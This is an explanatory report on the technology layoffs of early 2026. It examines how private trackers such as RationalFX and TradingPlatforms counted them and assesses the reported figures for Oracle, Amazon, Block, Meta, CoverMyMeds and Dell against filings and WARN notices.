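# Where the tech layoffs of early 2026 fell: countries, sectors and companies

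## Who counted the layoffs, and how?

Technology companies worldwide announced close to 80,000 job cuts in the first three months of 2026. The two largest rounds were at Oracle, the American database and cloud company, and at Amazon. No government agency keeps a worldwide tally of such cuts, so the numbers in the news come from private firms that compile press reports, company statements and official notices. The most quoted number that spring, 78,557, came from RationalFX, a firm that publishes material on foreign exchange. The business newspaper Nikkei Asia reported it in April. RationalFX assigned 59,510 of the cuts to 54 American companies, according to a press release printed by IT Edge News (2026).

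A second firm, TradingPlatforms, published a very similar count of 80,117 in mid-April. The usual sector figures come from this count. The release carried by IT Edge News (2026) gives 28,390 cuts in cloud computing and SaaS (software as a service, or programs rented over the internet) and 18,769 in e-commerce. The two counts are easily mixed up in news stories because they have close totals and similar wording, but the 59,510 figure is part of the 78,557 total, while the sector figures are part of the 80,117.

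### The two firms

Neither firm specialises in the labour market. Journalists describe RationalFX in different ways. The Manila Times' *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) calls it a London-based foreign exchange and financial research firm, TechTrends' *Tech Companies Laying Off Employees in 2026* (2026) calls it a personal finance and trading education platform, and LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) calls it a foreign exchange comparison site. The last description is probably the closest, since RationalFX keeps its layoffs report in a section of its website about forex brokers.

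RationalFX used to be a London payments company, founded in 2005, according to *RationalFX enters special administration* by Equals Money, a competitor. Its legal name was Rational Foreign Exchange Limited. The directors concluded that it was insolvent, and on 29 November 2023 it entered special administration, a British insolvency procedure for payment firms, according to the regulator's notice, *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* (FCA). It was still in special administration in July 2025, the date of the High Court of Justice's *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* (2025). It is unclear who now runs the site that issues the layoff reports, and "London-based" may describe the old company better than the present one.

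HR Dive (2026) describes TradingPlatforms, a UK company, as a "broker connection firm", which presumably means that it directs would-be traders to brokers. Both TradingPlatforms and RationalFX publish their layoff data for free and link to a company-by-company spreadsheet. RationalFX asks anyone who reuses its data to link back. Comparison sites often give away data in this way to attract visitors. This gives them a reason to publish often and lead with large totals, but not to invent entries.

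Nikkei Asia's story attached a better-known name to the number. TweakTown credited both Nikkei and RationalFX, and gave the period as 1 January to 1 April. Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026) credited only Nikkei, so its readers couldn't tell that a forex site had done the counting. RationalFX also miscalculated the American share as 76.7%, when 59,510 divided by 78,557 is 75.8%. Ben's Bites (2026) and TweakTown both repeated the error from Nikkei's story.

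### From a news story to a total

A layoff tracker is a running list of job cuts, usually with one line per company and date. RationalFX builds its count mostly from other people's trackers. According to the full text reposted in Africa Eye Report's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), RationalFX's February method starts with the list kept by TrueUp, a job portal for tech workers. Staff then search the technology news site TechCrunch, the tracker Layoffs.fyi, and several state databases of WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs that US law requires. They add up each company's cuts, assign them all to the country where the company has its headquarters, and rank the results.

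Counting layoffs by the company's headquarters country has a large effect on the national figures. If Amazon dismisses someone in Bengaluru or Luxembourg, that job is counted as American. Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to describe the American share as positions "located in the U.S."; it is the share cut by companies headquartered there.

The long source list also offers less assurance than it appears to, because TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi all rely on the same news stories and company statements. A wrong number in a widely read story can therefore appear in all three. RationalFX also states no rule for resolving disagreements between its sources. Layoffs.fyi counted 71,447 layoffs for the quarter, according to Salesforce Ben's *Tech layoffs on track to hit 1M since 2022* (2026). That is about 7,000 fewer than RationalFX's count, which draws on Layoffs.fyi.

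WARN notices are the most reliable of the sources because the law requires employers to file them. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 covers employers with 100 or more full-time workers. They must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or a mass layoff to the workers or their union, to the state and to local government. A plant closing means shutting a site, or a unit within it, and eliminating 50 or more jobs. A mass layoff means the loss of 500 or more jobs at one site within 30 days, or of 50 to 499 if they make up at least 33% of the workforce there. Some states have stricter rules, including California, which drops the 33% test, and New York, which requires 90 days' notice.

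These thresholds leave big gaps. A company can cut 400 people from a head office of 5,000 without owing any federal notice. WARN notices also don't cover jobs outside the United States. They are not enough for a worldwide count, so the trackers rely on press reports.

### Announced cuts, departures and headcount

RationalFX's figure of 78,557 layoffs is mostly a sum of announced cuts, meaning reductions that a company has declared or that reporters say it plans, although its release said that this many tech workers "have lost their jobs." A departure happens later, when the person leaves the payroll, and some announced cuts never lead to one. Net headcount change is the difference between staff numbers on two dates, so it reflects hiring and resignations as well as layoffs.

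Counts of the same layoff can differ widely, as an invented example shows. On 20 January a news site reports, citing unnamed insiders, that Fernhill Software will cut about 1,500 jobs. On 3 February the chief executive confirms a cut of up to 1,200. A careful tracker editor replaces the first figure with the second, but one who mistakes the confirmation for a second round adds them and records 2,700.

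Fernhill files WARN notices the same day for Denver, where it is cutting 520 jobs and passes the 500-job threshold, and for Austin, where it is cutting 120 of 300 and passes the 33% threshold. It files none for Atlanta, where it is cutting 90 of 600 jobs, only 15% of the site. The state databases therefore show 640 of the 730 jobs it is cutting in the United States. The company's other 470 cuts are abroad. In India, 250 people leave within weeks. In Germany, the company proposes 220 cuts, negotiates with the works council, and settles on 150 in the summer.

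On 1 April, the 640 people with WARN notices are still on the payroll, because their 60 days' notice from 3 February runs to 4 April. Only the 90 in Atlanta and the 250 in India have left. By the end of the year, 1,130 people have left because of the cut, another 500 have resigned, and Fernhill has hired 850.

| What someone might count | Fernhill's number |
|---|---|
| First news report | 1,500 |
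| Announced cut | 1,200 |
| Jobs in WARN notices | 640 |
| Departures by 1 April | 340 |
| Departures by the end of the year | 1,130 |
| Net headcount change over the year | −780 |

A count made RationalFX's way would show 1,200 for the first quarter, all of them under the United States.

RationalFX's list includes cuts that were only proposed. It counted 1,900 cuts at Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, in February. About 1,600 of those were a proposal for Sweden on which the company had only begun formal talks with the unions, according to the text in Africa Eye Report. TradingPlatforms also counts planned cuts. Its running total in Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026) included around 1,000 cuts that Walt Disney was still expected to make. In IT Edge News' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026),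 from August, the firm describes its figures as layoffs "announced or recorded."

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a widely reported monthly count of announced American job cuts. It counted more than 52,000 in the tech sector in the quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026). Counting announcements is a legitimate method, and the firm is open about using it, but the figures become misleading when someone treats announced cuts as actual departures or adds a headcount figure to them.

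Dell is probably an example of the second mistake. In March it said it had reduced its global staff by 10%, or nearly 11,000 people. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) listed this among recent job cuts, and Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes*, described it as 11,000 employees cut "so far this year." But Dell publishes its staff numbers once a year, in the annual report it files in March, and the figure appears to be the change since the previous report. If so, it combines layoffs with resignations and unfilled posts, and most of the reduction happened in 2025. RationalFX seems right to have left Dell out of its ten largest layoffs, where 11,000 would have ranked third.

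### How the total grew during the quarter

RationalFX published its count several times during the quarter. The February figures below come from the release in IT Edge News (2026) and the longer text in Africa Eye Report, and the March figures come from The Manila Times.

| RationalFX release | Worldwide total | At US companies | Number of US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 30,700 | 24,600 | 38 |
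| 9 March | 45,363 | 30,846 | 43 |
| End of the quarter | 78,557 | 59,510 | 54 |

Amazon's 16,000 cuts, announced in January, made up more than half of the February total. Several companies contributed to the rise to 45,363. WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, and ams OSRAM, an Austrian chipmaker, added about 2,000 each, and Block, the American payments company, went from 1,100 to 4,000. The March list has Block at 4,000, not 5,100, so RationalFX seems to have replaced the old number with the new one, as the careful editor does in the Fernhill example.

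The last and largest rise in the worldwide total, of 33,194 after 9 March, came mostly from Oracle. Oracle's entry was 254 in the March list, which TechTrends reproduced, and 25,254 by the end of the quarter. Someone had evidently added a round 25,000 to the earlier entry, assuming that the 25,000 did not already include the 254. That addition accounts for three quarters of the worldwide rise and for 25,000 of the 28,664 cuts added at American companies.

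### Why the second count doesn't confirm the first

TradingPlatforms also puts Oracle's layoffs at 25,254. Two teams working separately might both have arrived at "about 25,000," but they are unlikely to have matched to the last digit unless they drew on the same entry or one drew on the other.

The two lists have other similarities. Both have 4,450 cuts in Australia, 1,938 in Sweden and 1,196 in Singapore. TradingPlatforms names TrueUp, TechCrunch and WARN filings as its sources in April, and HR Dive's account of the June edition adds Layoffs.fyi. RationalFX names the same four. The wording is similar too. RationalFX wrote in February of "a structural shift in how technology companies operate," and TradingPlatforms wrote in April of "a deeper transformation in how technology companies operate," each at the end of a sentence about hiring during the pandemic.

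Both firms also forecast the year's total by dividing their count by the number of days it covered and multiplying by 365, so the forecasts can be used to date the counts. RationalFX projected 318,592 layoffs for 2026, which matches 78,557 over 90 days. Its February forecast of 273,305 matches a count over 41 days, which dates that count to 10 February. Its March forecast of 264,730 doesn't fit any whole number of days. TradingPlatforms projected 301,471, which matches 80,117 over 97 days, so its count ran to 7 April, although the text in Oman Observer presents it as the total for the first three months.

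TradingPlatforms counts 1,560 more cuts than RationalFX in total. It has 61,650 cuts at 62 American companies, 2,140 more than RationalFX, but 580 fewer in the rest of the world. It also has about 2,400 cuts at Meta, where RationalFX has 2,200. An extra week alone doesn't explain these differences. Somebody edited the TradingPlatforms list or worked from a later version of the shared sources.

The two firms' releases name different analysts and don't mention each other, but their method is older than either count. In Business Today's *2024 tech layoffs* (2024), a team at a third firm, BestBrokers, used wording very close to RationalFX's to describe taking TrueUp's list, adding up the cuts by company, sorting the companies by headquarters country and ranking them. A common owner or public-relations agency would explain the resemblance, but so would imitation, and none of the three firms has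 published anything that settles whether they are connected.

In each case, if the Oracle entry is too high by 5,000, both totals are too high by 5,000, and so are RationalFX's figure for the United States and TradingPlatforms' figure for cloud and SaaS.

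## Which companies cut the most jobs?

Oracle and Amazon cut far more jobs than any other technology company in the first quarter of 2026, according to the ten largest entries in RationalFX's end-of-quarter release, which IT Edge News printed. Block came third, with a quarter as many cuts as Amazon.

| Company | Headquarters | Business | Cuts | Share of 78,557 | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
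| Oracle | United States | Databases and cloud computing | 25,254 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Amazon | United States | Online retail and cloud computing | 16,000 | 20.4% | 52.5% |
| Block | United States | Payments | 4,000 | 5.1% | 57.6% |
| Meta | United States | Social media | 2,200 | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | Logistics software | 2,000 | 2.5% | 63.0% |
| ams OSRAM | Austria | Chips and lighting | 2,000 | 2.5% | 65.5% |
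| Ericsson | Sweden | Telecoms equipment | 1,900 | 2.4% | 67.9% |
| ASML | Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | 1,700 | 2.2% | 70.1% |
| Atlassian | Australia | Workplace software | 1,600 | 2.0% | 72.1% |
| CoverMyMeds | United States | Healthcare software | 1,500 | 1.9% | 74.0% |

Oracle made 32% of the cuts worldwide. Oracle and Amazon together made 52.5%, and the ten companies in the table made 74%, which leaves 20,403 cuts for everyone else. The American cuts are even more concentrated, with the five American companies in the table accounting for 48,954 of 59,510. The other 49 American companies average about 215 each, but most of them must have cut fewer than that, because Autodesk and Salesforce had already cut 1,000 each by February.

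The order at the top is fairly safe. Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2026* (2026) puts Oracle's cuts at about 30,000, and RationalFX's figure for Oracle would have to be more than 9,000 too high for Oracle to fall behind Amazon. Further down, small choices about which cuts to count change the ranking, because only 500 jobs separate fifth place from tenth. For Ericsson, Business Today counts only the 1,600 cuts in Sweden, which would put the company below ASML and level with Atlassian.

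Some entries are also better supported than others. Amazon and Block published their own numbers. Meta's figure seems to be the sum of two press reports, and CoverMyMeds' owner confirmed a layoff without giving a number.

### Amazon

On 28 January, Amazon senior vice president Beth Galetti told staff by email that the company was cutting about 16,000 roles (Amazon, 2026). She said Amazon wanted to reduce layers, give employees more responsibility for their own work and remove bureaucracy. She didn't cite AI as a reason in the email.

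It also doesn't give the cuts as a share of staff. Amazon employs roughly 1.5 million people, most of them in warehouses and delivery, so 16,000 job cuts is about 1% of its workforce. Business Today reports that the cuts fell on the cloud, retail and advertising divisions, and their share of Amazon's office staff must be several times higher.

Galetti wrote of "roles" rather than people, and Amazon offered most of the affected employees in the United States 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Some presumably found one. Many others could still have been on the payroll when RationalFX closed its count, because 90 days from 28 January is 28 April. The 16,000 is therefore a reliable figure for the announced cut, but an upper limit on the number of people who left because of it.

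Amazon's January cut of 16,000 jobs followed 14,000 corporate layoffs in October 2025, according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026). Galetti attributed the January round to teams that hadn't finished reorganising in the autumn. By that account, Amazon cut 30,000 roles in a single reorganisation over three months, more than Oracle's 25,254. Oracle ranks first partly because Amazon's October cuts fell in the previous year.

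Amazon's management explained the two rounds differently. In October the company blamed AI and concerns about its corporate culture, according to RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* (2026). In January Galetti cited only organizational layers and bureaucracy. She said broad cuts every few months were "not our plan," but that individual teams might keep making adjustments. Amazon then cut about 100 more jobs in its robotics unit, according to Business Today. RationalFX's rounded figure of 16,000 does not include those cuts.

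RationalFX's figures for 2025 call for more caution. In its February release, printed by IT Edge News, the firm counted 19,555 cuts at Amazon in all of 2025, which implies about 5,500 outside the October round. It ranked Amazon second, behind Nvidia with 33,900. The Nvidia figure can't be right, since the chipmaker had only about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025 and was growing. RationalFX probably meant Intel, another chipmaker, which was making very large cuts at the time.

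### Block

Block cut a far larger share of its workforce than Amazon did. Fortune (2026) put the share at roughly 40%, and RTÉ put it at nearly half.

Block itself published both versions on 26 February. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that American listed companies file to disclose important events, the company said it expected to reduce its workforce by "more than 40%." In the attached letter to shareholders, also published separately as the *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that he was reducing the company "by nearly half," from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

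Dorsey's own numbers support the lower share, a little over 40%. Block had 10,205 employees at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Block, Inc. (XYZ)* (2026), so a drop to 6,000 is a cut of 41%. Cutting nearly half would have meant losing close to 5,000 people. The "more than 40%" figure also carries more legal weight. Block noted in the filing that the letter doesn't count as "filed" under the section of securities law that makes companies liable for misleading statements, but it made no such exception for the passage with the 40% figure.

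RationalFX's figure of 4,000 is slightly low. Dorsey wrote that "over 4,000" people were being asked to leave or entering consultation, the formal talks that some countries require before a dismissal. Based on the staff numbers, the total was probably about 4,200.

Block said in the body of the filing that it was cutting jobs to align its structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities." Dorsey argued more directly in the letter that AI tools had changed how to run a company and that a much smaller team could now do more. He did not cite financial trouble, and Block's gross profit had grown 17% in 2025, to $10.36 billion. He also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

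The company expected to pay between $450 million and $500 million for the cuts, mainly in severance, notice pay and benefits. It planned to book most of the cost in the first quarter and finish the cuts by the end of June.

On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported from unnamed sources that Block might cut up to 10% of its staff in annual performance reviews. RationalFX closed its February count three days later, and the 1,100 cuts it listed for Block probably came from that report. Block began the year with 10,205 employees and still had more than 10,000 on 26 February, so few people can have left in between unless it was hiring quickly. Replacing the 1,100 with the 4,000 cuts Dorsey announced should therefore leave out few earlier job losses.

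### Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, comes fourth with 2,200 cuts. RationalFX listed 1,500 Meta job cuts in February, and Business Today gives the same number for January. In March the company laid off another 700 people from Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, according to Quinn. RationalFX almost certainly added these two figures to get 2,200.

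Meta's first-quarter cuts were small compared with Block's. Meta announced a much larger round of 8,000 job cuts after the quarter ended, and RTÉ reported that this was 10% of its worldwide workforce. That implies Meta had about 80,000 employees, so the first-quarter cuts affected less than 3% of them.

In January, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that 2026 would be the year AI began to dramatically change how the company worked, that investment in AI tools would involve "flattening teams," and that one talented person could now finish projects that used to need many. But his remarks were about Meta as a whole and don't explain why Reality Labs in particular lost jobs.

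### CoverMyMeds

The tenth entry, CoverMyMeds, is the weakest of the four. The company is based in Columbus, Ohio, belongs to the American drug distributor McKesson, and makes software that doctors and pharmacies use to get insurers' approval for prescriptions. On 27 March it told employees by email that it was moving services between parts of the business and would lay off several teams, according to Hoodline's *CoverMyMeds Quietly Axes Columbus Teams, Stirring Fresh Jitters After 2023 Layoffs* (2026), which took the news from The Columbus Dispatch.

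McKesson confirmed the cuts in a statement to WOSU, the local public broadcaster (*Columbus-based CoverMyMeds eliminating positions in restructuring*, 2026). The company said it was moving resources from "some legacy services" to newer products and that this would affect the jobs of "some individuals," but it didn't say how many.

RationalFX's figure of 1,500 layoffs is hard to reconcile with that statement because it is close to the size of the whole company. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at CoverMyMeds?* (2026), from a workforce-data firm, estimates that the company had about 1,706 employees in March 2026. Built In's *CoverMyMeds Leadership & Management* (2026), a page on a technology jobs site, gives 1,517. On those numbers, the layoff would have removed between 88% and 99% of the employees. That would amount to closing the company, yet McKesson spoke of its long-term strategy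 for CoverMyMeds. Somebody may have mistaken the number of employees for the number of layoffs, and RationalFX may have copied the error.

Official notices don't settle whether McKesson laid off 1,500 people, concentrated in Columbus. A layoff of that size there would have required a WARN notice in Ohio, but the *McKesson* page of US WARN layoff notices, a compilation of state filings, lists only one notice from the company in 2026, for 78 jobs in New York.

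But the compilation seems to be incomplete for this company. CoverMyMeds cut about 815 jobs in 2023, when it closed its office in Scottsdale, Arizona. The compilation lists the 252 Scottsdale jobs under McKesson's name but has no Ohio notice for that year. CoverMyMeds may file in Ohio under its own name, so a search for McKesson would miss the notice.

The real number could be anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred or more. An error in this entry hardly affects the worldwide total, since the entry is less than 2% of it, but it may well have kept another company out of the top ten. Autodesk, Salesforce and the British online grocer Ocado each had 1,000 cuts in RationalFX's February list.

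### Does Dell belong in the ranking?

RationalFX's ten leave out Dell, the American computer maker, whose reported 11,000 cuts would rank third.

In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), Dell Technologies reported about 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026, the last day of its fiscal year. It had reported 108,000 a year earlier, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*, which dates the new filing to 16 March. The difference of 11,000 is a net change in headcount, and it was Dell's third fall of about 10% in three years.

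| Dell's fiscal year | Employees at the end | Change | Severance charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 133,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 120,000 | −13,000 | $648 million |
| 2025 | 108,000 | −12,000 | $693 million |
| 2026 (to 30 January 2026) | 97,000 | −11,000 | $569 million |

RationalFX's total excludes Dell. Including it would raise the total to 89,557 job cuts and lower Oracle and Amazon's combined share from 52.5% to 46%.

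The effect on the count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas may be larger still. Quinn's article on that count names Dell's 11,000 among the recent cuts, which suggests that Challenger included it in the 52,050 tech cuts it recorded for the quarter. If so, Dell accounts for 21% of the quarter's cuts and more than half of the 18,720 in March. Without Dell, the quarter's total would be 41,050, up 11% from 37,097 a year earlier instead of the widely reported 40%. Removing Dell from the 2026 figure alone would be unfair if Challenger's figure for early 2025 included the fall of 12,000 in Dell's previous annual report.

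Layoffs.fyi also lists 11,000 job cuts at Dell, according to Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the tracker's pages. But the tracker's first-quarter total of 71,447 is very unlikely to have included them. Business Today's article gives the same total for more than 80 companies and names nine of them, whose cuts add up to about 57,800. Adding Dell would leave fewer than 3,000 cuts for the 70 or more other companies. Layoffs.fyi probably either added Dell later or lists it without counting it in the total.

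A tracker could reasonably count Dell's 11,000 lost jobs. Trackers already date layoffs by when the news comes out rather than when people leave, and the size of Dell's reduction became public only with the filing, so March 2026 is arguably the right date. Ignoring annual reports also makes companies that shrink quietly look better than those that announce their cuts. Some of the 11,000 were certainly layoffs, because Dell recorded $569 million in severance charges for the year.

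But Dell's fiscal year began on 1 February 2025 and overlaps with the first quarter of 2026 by only 30 days. If the staff shrank at an even pace, about 900 of the 11,000 jobs disappeared in January 2026 and the rest in 2025. The filing's staff number does not cover February or March.

It is also unclear how many of the 11,000 were layoffs, because Dell didn't separate them from other reductions, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* pointed out. Dell attributed the fall to reorganisations, limits on outside hiring and "other actions."

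A sale may also have reduced Dell's headcount. Sophos, a security company, bought Dell's subsidiary Secureworks on 3 February 2025, two days into the fiscal year. If the earlier figure of 108,000 included Secureworks' staff, the sale removed them from the count.

Dell may instead have laid off more people than its headcount fell by and replaced some of them, as the invented company Fernhill did.

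The strongest reason for leaving Dell out is consistency, since its entry is the only one in RationalFX's top ten based on a year's change in headcount. Block's staff also shrank in 2025, by 1,167 people or about 10%, but RationalFX's figure of 4,000 for Block doesn't include them. A tracker that added Dell's 11,000 would have to add Block's 1,167 too, then check every other company's annual report and decide how to treat those that had grown. It would also risk counting some people twice, since any Dell layoffs reported in the press during 2025 could already be in that year's totals.

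For a count of one quarter's layoffs, RationalFX's choice is the better one, although the firm states no rule that would explain it.

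## How many people did Oracle lay off, and where did they work?

Oracle has not published how many people it laid off, though it accounts for almost a third of RationalFX's worldwide total. RationalFX's figure of 25,254 appears to be the midpoint of a bank's February forecast plus 254 jobs that ended in 2025. Oracle's own staff numbers are consistent with a cut of that size or a much smaller one. Oracle laid off people in at least five countries: the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay.

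### The emails of 31 March

On 5 March, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources saying that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs across several divisions, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026). Oracle's executives neither confirmed nor denied this on their quarterly call with investors.

On Tuesday 31 March, employees in several countries received an email from "Oracle Leadership" at about 6 a.m. local time. Neither the personnel department nor their managers had warned them. The company told them that it had eliminated their roles as part of a broader organisational change and that this was their last working day. Oracle immediately cut off their system access. The Next Web reported that the cuts had reached Canada, Mexico and Uruguay before the American emails went out.

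Many of the Americans remained employed after their last working day. Oracle (2026) told the state of Missouri that it was notifying staff at its Kansas City campus between 27 and 31 March, and that their jobs would end between 26 May and 1 June. These staff stayed on the payroll for about two months after they stopped working.

Oracle gave journalists no total. CNBC reported "thousands" of layoffs, citing two people familiar with the matter, and Oracle declined to comment on the report, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026). Oracle also declined to comment to the trade magazine CRN, according to the magazine's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* (2026). *Oracle reveals who it laid off at company*, an article carried by the news app Newswav, said Oracle had "announced" up to 30,000 job losses, but the company had made no such announcement.

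Business Today's *Oracle lays off thousands globally, India cuts may reach 12,000* (2026) reported cuts in Oracle's health, sales, cloud and customer-success divisions, and at NetSuite, which sells business software to smaller companies. CRN also reported cuts to security teams, and said those dismissed included managers and directors as well as engineers. Employees posting on Reddit and on Blind, an anonymous forum for office workers, described cuts of at least 30% in two units. Those posts are weak evidence for the company as a whole, because people in the worst-hit teams had the most reason to write.

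Oracle's letter to Missouri is more precise because the company attached a list of job titles. The list covers 539 people, including 85 software developers, 42 product managers, 21 junior telephone-sales staff, three vice presidents and four clinical terminologists, who maintain the medical vocabulary inside health-record software. Cerner, the health-records company that Oracle bought in 2022, was based in Kansas City.

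### Where the figure of 25,254 came from

RationalFX did not explain how it reached its number for Oracle. In its end-of-quarter release, which IT Edge News published as *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026), the firm listed only the four sources it uses for every company.

The only detailed estimate came from TD Cowen, an American investment bank, and predated the layoffs. Capacity (2026), a trade publication for the data-centre industry, reported on 2 February that the bank thought Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs. TD Cowen had calculated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could require $156 billion of capital spending. To help pay for it, Oracle might cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, which could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, or sell Cerner.

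TD Cowen was describing job cuts Oracle could make, eight weeks before anyone received an email. Its estimate was also rough. The savings come to $333,000 to $400,000 per job, which looks high for one year's pay at a company with nearly two-thirds of its staff outside the United States. The bank may have counted several years of savings, or costs other than pay.

After 31 March, journalists used the same range as an estimate of how many people Oracle had laid off. The Next Web wrote that the cuts would reach 20,000 to 30,000 people, "roughly 18%" of a workforce of 162,000. But 18% of 162,000 is about 29,000, close to the top of the range, and 20,000 would be about 12%.

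Trackers then chose different figures from TD Cowen's range. LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) lists 30,000 layoffs for 31 March, citing CNBC, although CNBC had reported only "thousands". The entry's note also mentions TD Cowen's range. LayoffCheck adds Oracle's California notices from the following day to the 30,000, so it probably counts those people twice.

Layoffs.fyi seems to have used 30,000 for Oracle too. By 31 March it had counted about 40,480 job cuts that year at more than 70 companies, according to RTÉ. Its eventual total for the quarter was 71,447 at more than 80 companies. An Oracle entry of 30,000 would explain almost all of the 30,967 increase.

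RationalFX added a round 25,000 to its earlier Oracle entry of 254, and 25,000 is the midpoint of TD Cowen's range. RationalFX's February release, in IT Edge News (2026), doesn't mention Oracle, so it is unclear from the release whether the data already included the 254.

The figure of 254 probably came from a mistake in the press. On 21 January, Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* (2026) reported that Oracle was about to cut 254 jobs around San Francisco: 187 in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara. Semjonova's *Oracle Lays Off 250+ in Bay Area With AI Project Teams Affected* (2026) also presented the cut as new.

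It was more than four months old. US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America*, a page compiled from state records, lists notices from 2 September 2025 for exactly 187, 36 and 31 jobs at the same three sites, all ending on 3 November. The page lists no Oracle notices between early October and 31 March. LayoffCheck also files the 254 jobs under September 2025.

No source confirms that RationalFX used the January stories or TD Cowen's midpoint. The firm may have copied the whole figure from another tracker, TrueUp, but that would leave open how TrueUp got it. Still, the numbers match closely enough that adding the two is the most likely explanation. If so, 254 of the cuts belong to the previous year, and the other 25,000 are the midpoint between two round numbers in TD Cowen's forecast.

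### What Oracle's staff numbers show

Oracle publishes its headcount once a year. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to 31 May 2026, lists about 141,000 full-time employees, 21,000 fewer than in the previous report.

| Where they worked | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 (−16%) |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 (−12%) |
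| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 (−13%) |

Of the employees who remained, 43,000 worked in research and development, 34,000 in services, 26,000 in cloud and software operations, 25,000 in sales and marketing, 11,000 in administration and 2,000 in hardware.

Oracle's headcount fall of 21,000 is close to RationalFX's figure of 25,254, but the two numbers measure different things. The headcount change covers twelve months, which included another large round of layoffs. Eurofound (2025), the European Union agency that monitors big restructurings, recorded a September 2025 plan to cut more than 3,000 positions worldwide, including 404 in Romania. Those cuts were due to take effect between November and January.

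Hiring and resignations also affect the headcount, and Oracle kept recruiting during the year. It reported filling 20% of its open positions above entry level with internal candidates, which implies that most of the others went to outsiders. It also said it had spent some of its restructuring savings on "resources and geographies" better suited to its cloud business.

Some of the Americans Oracle laid off in March were still employees on 31 May, when the company counted its staff. About 1,200 people in California and Washington state had leaving dates of 1 June.

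The calculation below shows how much these things matter. It assumes that 3,000 people left in the autumn round and that 2,000 of those laid off in March were still on the payroll at the end of May. Both numbers are illustrative guesses. The last column shows the hiring, minus resignations and retirements, that would have left Oracle with 141,000 people at the end of the year.

| People laid off in March | Gone by 31 May | Hiring minus other departures |
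|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 23,000 | +5,000 |
| 30,000 | 28,000 | +10,000 |

All four rows are possible. If 8,000 people resigned and were not replaced, Oracle would lose about 5% of its workforce, which is unremarkable for a company trying to save money. A gain of 5,000 is also possible because Oracle was expanding its cloud business quickly, with capital spending up from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in a year. The staff numbers therefore neither confirm nor refute RationalFX's figure.

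A figure near 20,000 is easier to believe than one near 30,000. If Oracle only replaced the people who resigned, the March layoffs came to about 20,000, the bottom of TD Cowen's range. For the layoffs to reach 30,000, Oracle would have had to replace everyone who resigned and add another 10,000 people in the same year as the largest layoff in its history.

The weakest assumption here is that 2,000 people were still on the payroll. For each additional thousand, Oracle would have needed to hire a thousand fewer people, which would make the higher estimates more plausible. But the number can't be very large unless something other than the layoffs explains why Oracle's American staff had already fallen by 9,000.

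Oracle's restructuring costs give a second, rougher check. They rose to $1.78 billion in the year to May 2026, from $299 million the year before. The $1.78 billion covers severance, cancelled contracts and certain other exit costs, mostly under a single plan. The same report also gives totals of $1.84 billion and $374 million, which include other operating expenses.

By the end of February, Oracle had recorded $982 million, according to The Next Web. That leaves about $800 million for the three months that included the layoffs, or $32,000 per person if it laid off 25,000 people and $80,000 if it laid off 10,000. Either amount is reasonable for a workforce divided between countries with very different salaries. For comparison, Block expected to pay more than $100,000 for each person it dismissed.

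The costs are evidence against a small layoff. If Oracle had dismissed only 3,000 people in March, $800 million would be about $267,000 each. The costs can't be used to estimate the number more closely, because companies may record severance as soon as they expect to pay it and can estimate the amount, so some of the $982 million may also have been for the March layoffs.

### Why the official notices show only 1,750 jobs

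Oracle's WARN notices are the only place where the company itself put numbers on the layoffs. It filed them in four states that spring.

| State | Sites and jobs | Total | Jobs end |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Redwood City 310, Santa Clara 184, Pleasanton 158, Santa Monica 50 | 702 | 1 June |
| Missouri | Kansas City 539 | 539 | 26 May to 1 June |
| Washington | Seattle and remote workers 475 | 475 | 1 June |
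| New York | Valhalla 34 | 34 | 1 July |
| All four | | 1,750 | |

The California numbers come from the state's official list, California EDD's *WARN Report*. *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), a page on WARNact, a site that collects notices from the states, lists the same four California entries and the same total of 1,750 for the year.

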